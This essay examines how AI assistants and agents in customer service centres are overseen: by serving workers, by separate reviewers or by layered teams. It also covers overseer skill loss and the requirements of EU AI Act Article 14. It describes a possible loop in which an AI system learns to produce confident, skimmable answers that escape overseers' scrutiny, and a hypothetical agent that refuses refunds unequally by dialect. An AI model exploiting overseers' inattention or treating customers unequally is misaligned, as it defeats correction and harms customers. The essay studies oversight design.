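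Li's distinction between operational and constitutive metis also limits where the argument applies. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, which automation can gradually absorb. Constitutive metis is knowledge that arises in an encounter and is destroyed by formalisation, such as an oncologist's sense of what "quality of life" means to one patient. (Here "constitutive" describes a kind of knowledge, not a causal role.) Most of what service workers know about product pages, street names and refund procedures looks operational.

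Li names five features that make a task resist automation: irreversible consequences, dependence on relationships, vague or contested norms, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to answer for the result. Li recommends a human lead where at least three are strongly present. The lamp dispute has perhaps one, since somebody must answer for the refund. A request for an emergency hardship payment could easily have three, because the caller may lose their home, "hardship" has no exact meaning, and an official must answer for the decision. For well-structured tasks with occasional exceptions, which probably include most of a shop's service chats, Li accepts that the AI can act and a person can review.

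Workers learn a great deal from practice, including mistakes they share with their colleagues. For example, everyone at a centre may believe that the free-delivery threshold applies to the total after discount codes, when the shop's terms say it applies to the total before them. Workers will then approve a draft that repeats the error, and asking a colleague won't help.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and 50 of those repeat a mistake that all the workers share. A worker catches none of these 50 and 80% of the other 50, so 60 wrong drafts get through. A second worker with the same training catches eight more, which leaves 52. If an outside reviewer does the second check instead and catches half of the errors of each kind, only 30 remain, even though the reviewer is worse than the workers at catching ordinary errors.

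Workers can also pick up mistakes from the AI. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor who oversees a system that warns of deteriorating patients. After long use, the doctor's idea of what danger looks like comes partly from the system, even when she overrules it. This makes her oversight precarious, because a good check has to be at least partly independent of what it checks. Similarly, newer workers at the American software company, who came to write more like its top performers with the assistant's help, may have learned to recognise good answers but also to find the model's habitual errors normal.

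Checking properly always means redoing some of the judgement, whether a worker or an outsider does it. The worker can do it faster because the order is already open and the customer is there to answer questions. At Alibaba, workers were active for about 248 seconds in an average chat. If a worker takes 30 seconds to open one more page and an outsider has to repeat the whole chat's work, the outsider's check takes about eight times as long.

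But an outsider could check only a sample of the chats. Redoing one in 50 would take about five seconds per chat on average, less than the worker's 30-second check on each. This wouldn't protect the customers in the other 49 chats, but it could reveal faults in the system that somebody could then fix for everyone. Li's choice between redoing and deferring applies to individual answers, and sampling avoids it when checking the system as a whole.

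**From knowledge to assignment.** The conclusion also requires that workers can act on what they know. A worker with the right knowledge may still send a bad draft because of a handling-time target, a compulsory script or a scoring system that counts every departure from the AI's answer. This objection does not affect Li's points about knowledge, and a centre could answer much of it by removing these pressures.

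### The case for separate oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the opposite view. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. The framework separates a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene in it. It came out of a 2025 research seminar, and Baum and Laux are among its many authors, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

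Independence is one of three reasons to make oversight a separate layer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that nobody who benefits when an AI output is approved should also oversee it. A worker who is paid for each finished chat benefits from every approval, and so does a team leader whose bonus depends on the team's speed. A reviewer with a different manager and no volume target can say that the assistant is wrong without losing anything. An outsider may also question a habit that the team takes for granted.

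Making oversight a separate task also makes responsibility clearer. If checking is just something good workers do along the way, a centre cannot tell whether anyone did it or ask anyone why it failed. It can also blame the worker who happened to be on the chat for a fault in the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility for failures from designers to overseers, who become scapegoats. If the centre names a reviewer, it has to decide what that person should look for, how much time they need and what they may stop.

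Some faults are invisible in any one conversation. If a fault affects one chat in 1,000, a worker who handles 45 chats a day sees it about once every 22 working days and will probably take it for a one-off. In a centre with 300 such workers, it occurs 13 or 14 times a day, which is easy to see in the combined records.

Unequal treatment is harder still to notice. An AI agent might refuse 13% of refund requests from customers who write in a regional dialect and 10% of all others. A worker who saw 100 requests from each group would see 13 refusals and 10, and couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance. Someone with records of 10,000 requests from each group would see 1,300 refusals and 1,000, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Even a skilled and well-meaning worker would miss the pattern, because their own chats contain too little evidence of it.

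The case for separate oversight is therefore strongest for shared mistakes and patterns across many chats, where the case for built-in oversight is weakest. The case for separate oversight is weaker when a single customer is about to get a wrong answer. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods. Baum and Laux add that a person who moves from doing a task to monitoring it has to stay just as alert, without the involvement that kept them alert before.

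A separate layer of oversight does not guarantee clear responsibility either. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each rely on the other.

### One person in both roles

Many centres cannot afford separate overseers for live conversations, so the worker who serves the customer also has to check the AI. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that one person can hold. Their example is a radiologist who uses an AI system for a diagnosis, overrides it when it is wrong and reports recurring errors to others.

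Baum and Laux call this role duality and regard it as a problem. Someone who must act for the process to work is part of it and has an interest in getting it finished. The role makes them familiar with the task, but it can also make them lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

Service centre workers can hold two roles in two ways, and each needs a different remedy. A worker with an AI assistant is both gate and checker for the same reply, so they have to doubt a reply they are trying to finish. This conflict gets worse if they later review chats that went out under their own name, because every error they find is also their own. Alibaba's supervisors held their two roles in different chats, as gate in their own and switch in the AI agent's. They had no particular reason to defend the agent's answers, but the two roles competed for their attention. Less work would help these supervisors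 more than it would help the assistant's user, who would still be judging a reply they wanted to finish.

Baum and Laux suggest two responses. One is to add an independent, higher-level overseer who looks at patterns or at compliance with the rules. The other is to design the system to expose disagreement between the worker's judgement and an independent benchmark.

A simple way to expose disagreement is to have workers record their own view before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. In the lamp dispute, the worker would choose "charge wrong" or "charge right" before the draft appeared, and the software would flag any conflict. Doing this in every chat would lose much of the time the assistant saves. A centre could instead ask for it in a random 5% of chats and in all large refusals, which would also show regularly how often workers and the AI disagree. Workers and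 the AI can still make the same mistake, so someone would need to check some of the agreed answers against the rules.

### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Both views assume that somebody has the skill to check the AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems wears that skill away: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens.

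The proposed mechanism has several steps. People who use AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, so they get worse at both. Beginners may never learn the task at all. Overseers who face a stream of requests for approval stop reading them closely and judge them by signs such as fluent wording. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed answers that overseers check even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a possible feedback loop and have not observed it in a service centre.

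When an AI agent in a service centre takes the standard cases and leaves the difficult ones to workers, the workers' general ability to diagnose problems may hold up or even improve. The danger is that they stop practising the standard procedures, which they need to know to supervise the agent. For example, a worker who joins after the agent has taken over all password resets may have to judge resets without ever having done one.

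*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, essay writing and other work unlike that of service centres. Gaube and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who observed doctors performing colonoscopies and found signs of skill loss after exposure to AI. Results from the American software company seem to conflict with this, since workers there stayed faster during outages, when they didn't have the assistant. But these workers were still learning the job, and their speed doesn't measure how well they would catch a modern system's mistakes.

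Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This reply is stronger for AI agents than for AI assistants, because assistants produce drafts, which are more like search results.

Service can also improve even when workers become worse at catching errors. If an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that workers catch falls from 80% to 40%, the errors that reach customers fall from 2% of answers to 1.2%. The average customer is better off, but workers now miss most of the AI system's remaining errors, which matters most if the missed errors are the serious ones.

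The remedies include working regularly without AI, rotating between tasks and removing targets that penalise workers for scrutiny. Unaided practice need not reduce output much. If an assistant raises output by 15%, as it did at the software company, a centre that switches it off for one working day in 20 loses about 0.7% of its output. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, go further and argue that schools and professional training should develop oversight as a general human capacity, though they offer no data on whether this would work.

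Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long overseers spend on each review. If review times fall while the approval rate stays constant, overseers may be paying less attention, but they may equally have become quicker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance that employers could reuse to evaluate performance. Workers who already fear that managers will use call transcripts against them have reason to worry about this.

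### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the service centre) to put in place, or do both.

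The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

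Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned" but does not specify whether they should be the workers who use the system. Baum and Laux read it as requiring a corrective role with real capacity to intervene. They contrast it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, under which a perfunctory approval click might be enough because the article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". But Article 14 mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so the person who makes the decision can presumably also be the overseer. Article 14 therefore allows the overseer to be either the worker or someone else, provided that person can do what it describes. It also sets no minimum time for a check.

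Most service chats, including a dispute about an $8 delivery charge, fall outside the high-risk categories. The table draws mainly on examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, which covers public benefits, credit, insurance and emergency calls. The last row is based on the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I*, which includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

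| Use of AI in a service centre | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether a caller should get unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility for care benefits | Yes |
| Answering a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, if the handler must review the information |
| Summarising a conversation with a benefits applicant | Exempt, if the handler took part and can check the summary |
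| Scoring a customer's creditworthiness for a loan | Yes |
| Explaining a loan form, or handling complaints about a refusal | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Managing health insurance claims | No |
| Helping an emergency call-taker judge how urgent a call is | Yes |
| Transcribing emergency calls without classifying them | No |
| Scoring workers' calls to evaluate their performance | Probably |

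The exemption for summaries rests on the assumption that oversight is part of the case handler's job. A summary counts as a supporting element, and the system therefore falls outside Article 14, because the case handler was in the conversation and can check it. If a benefits office gives its case handlers no time to correct summaries, the exemption will depend on a check that does not happen in practice.

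Complaint handling is another gap. A refused loan applicant might complain that the credit-scoring system missed a repaid debt. The scoring system is high-risk, but the AI system that receives the complaint usually isn't, so Article 14 would not require anyone to be able to override that system if it dismissed the complaint.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the categories in the table and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Details of the classification may also change. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's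 guidelines on it as a draft, open for consultation until 23 June 2026.

### Layered designs and how to test them

Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. In a service centre, workers would check individual answers in real time, analysts would look for faults across many chats and get the system changed, and compliance staff would check that the system's decisions respect the law and the company's contracts. In the lamp dispute, the worker would correct the draft, an analyst would notice 40 similar corrections, and a compliance officer would ask whether the shop may charge for delivery after promising it for free.

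This division makes sense because each layer can find errors that the others would miss. It also lets the centre use a worker's knowledge beyond one chat, if corrections reach the analyst. But the layers do not replace one another, and having independent analysts does not give hurried workers time to check. A centre with three layers may also become complacent if workers rely on analysts to find errors and analysts assume workers have already caught them.

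Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them document responsibilities and spot gaps, but they did not measure whether layers of oversight reduced errors. Existing evidence from service centres gives little support to either view. At Alibaba, workers using the assistant filtered out few mismatched suggestions, and supervisors of the AI agent did not intervene in the chats that caused most of the fall in ratings.

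A fair test would give three groups the same AI system and the same total working time. The first group would be workers who check the AI's answers while serving customers. The second would be reviewers who had recently done that job, and the third would be reviewers who had never done it. The centre would plant errors, with a safeguard to protect customers. Some errors would be obvious on the page, some would take local knowledge to spot, some would repeat the centre's own misconceptions, and some would show up only across hundreds of chats.

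If both groups with experience caught far more of the local errors than the third group, the results would support the claim that checking depends on knowledge from practice. They would favour assigning oversight to serving workers only if those workers also did better than the reviewers who had left the job, in the same time. The results would support separate oversight if reviewers found more of the shared misconceptions than serving workers did, or if serving workers caught fewer errors when the centre tightened its targets while reviewers caught as many as before.

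The test would have to run for a year or more, because reviewers fresh from the job still know what the workers know. If the reviewers' results declined the longer they were away from the job, rotation would be better than a permanent review team. If current workers' results also declined, but a randomly chosen group that regularly worked without AI kept its skill, Mitchell and colleagues' warning would apply to service centres as well.
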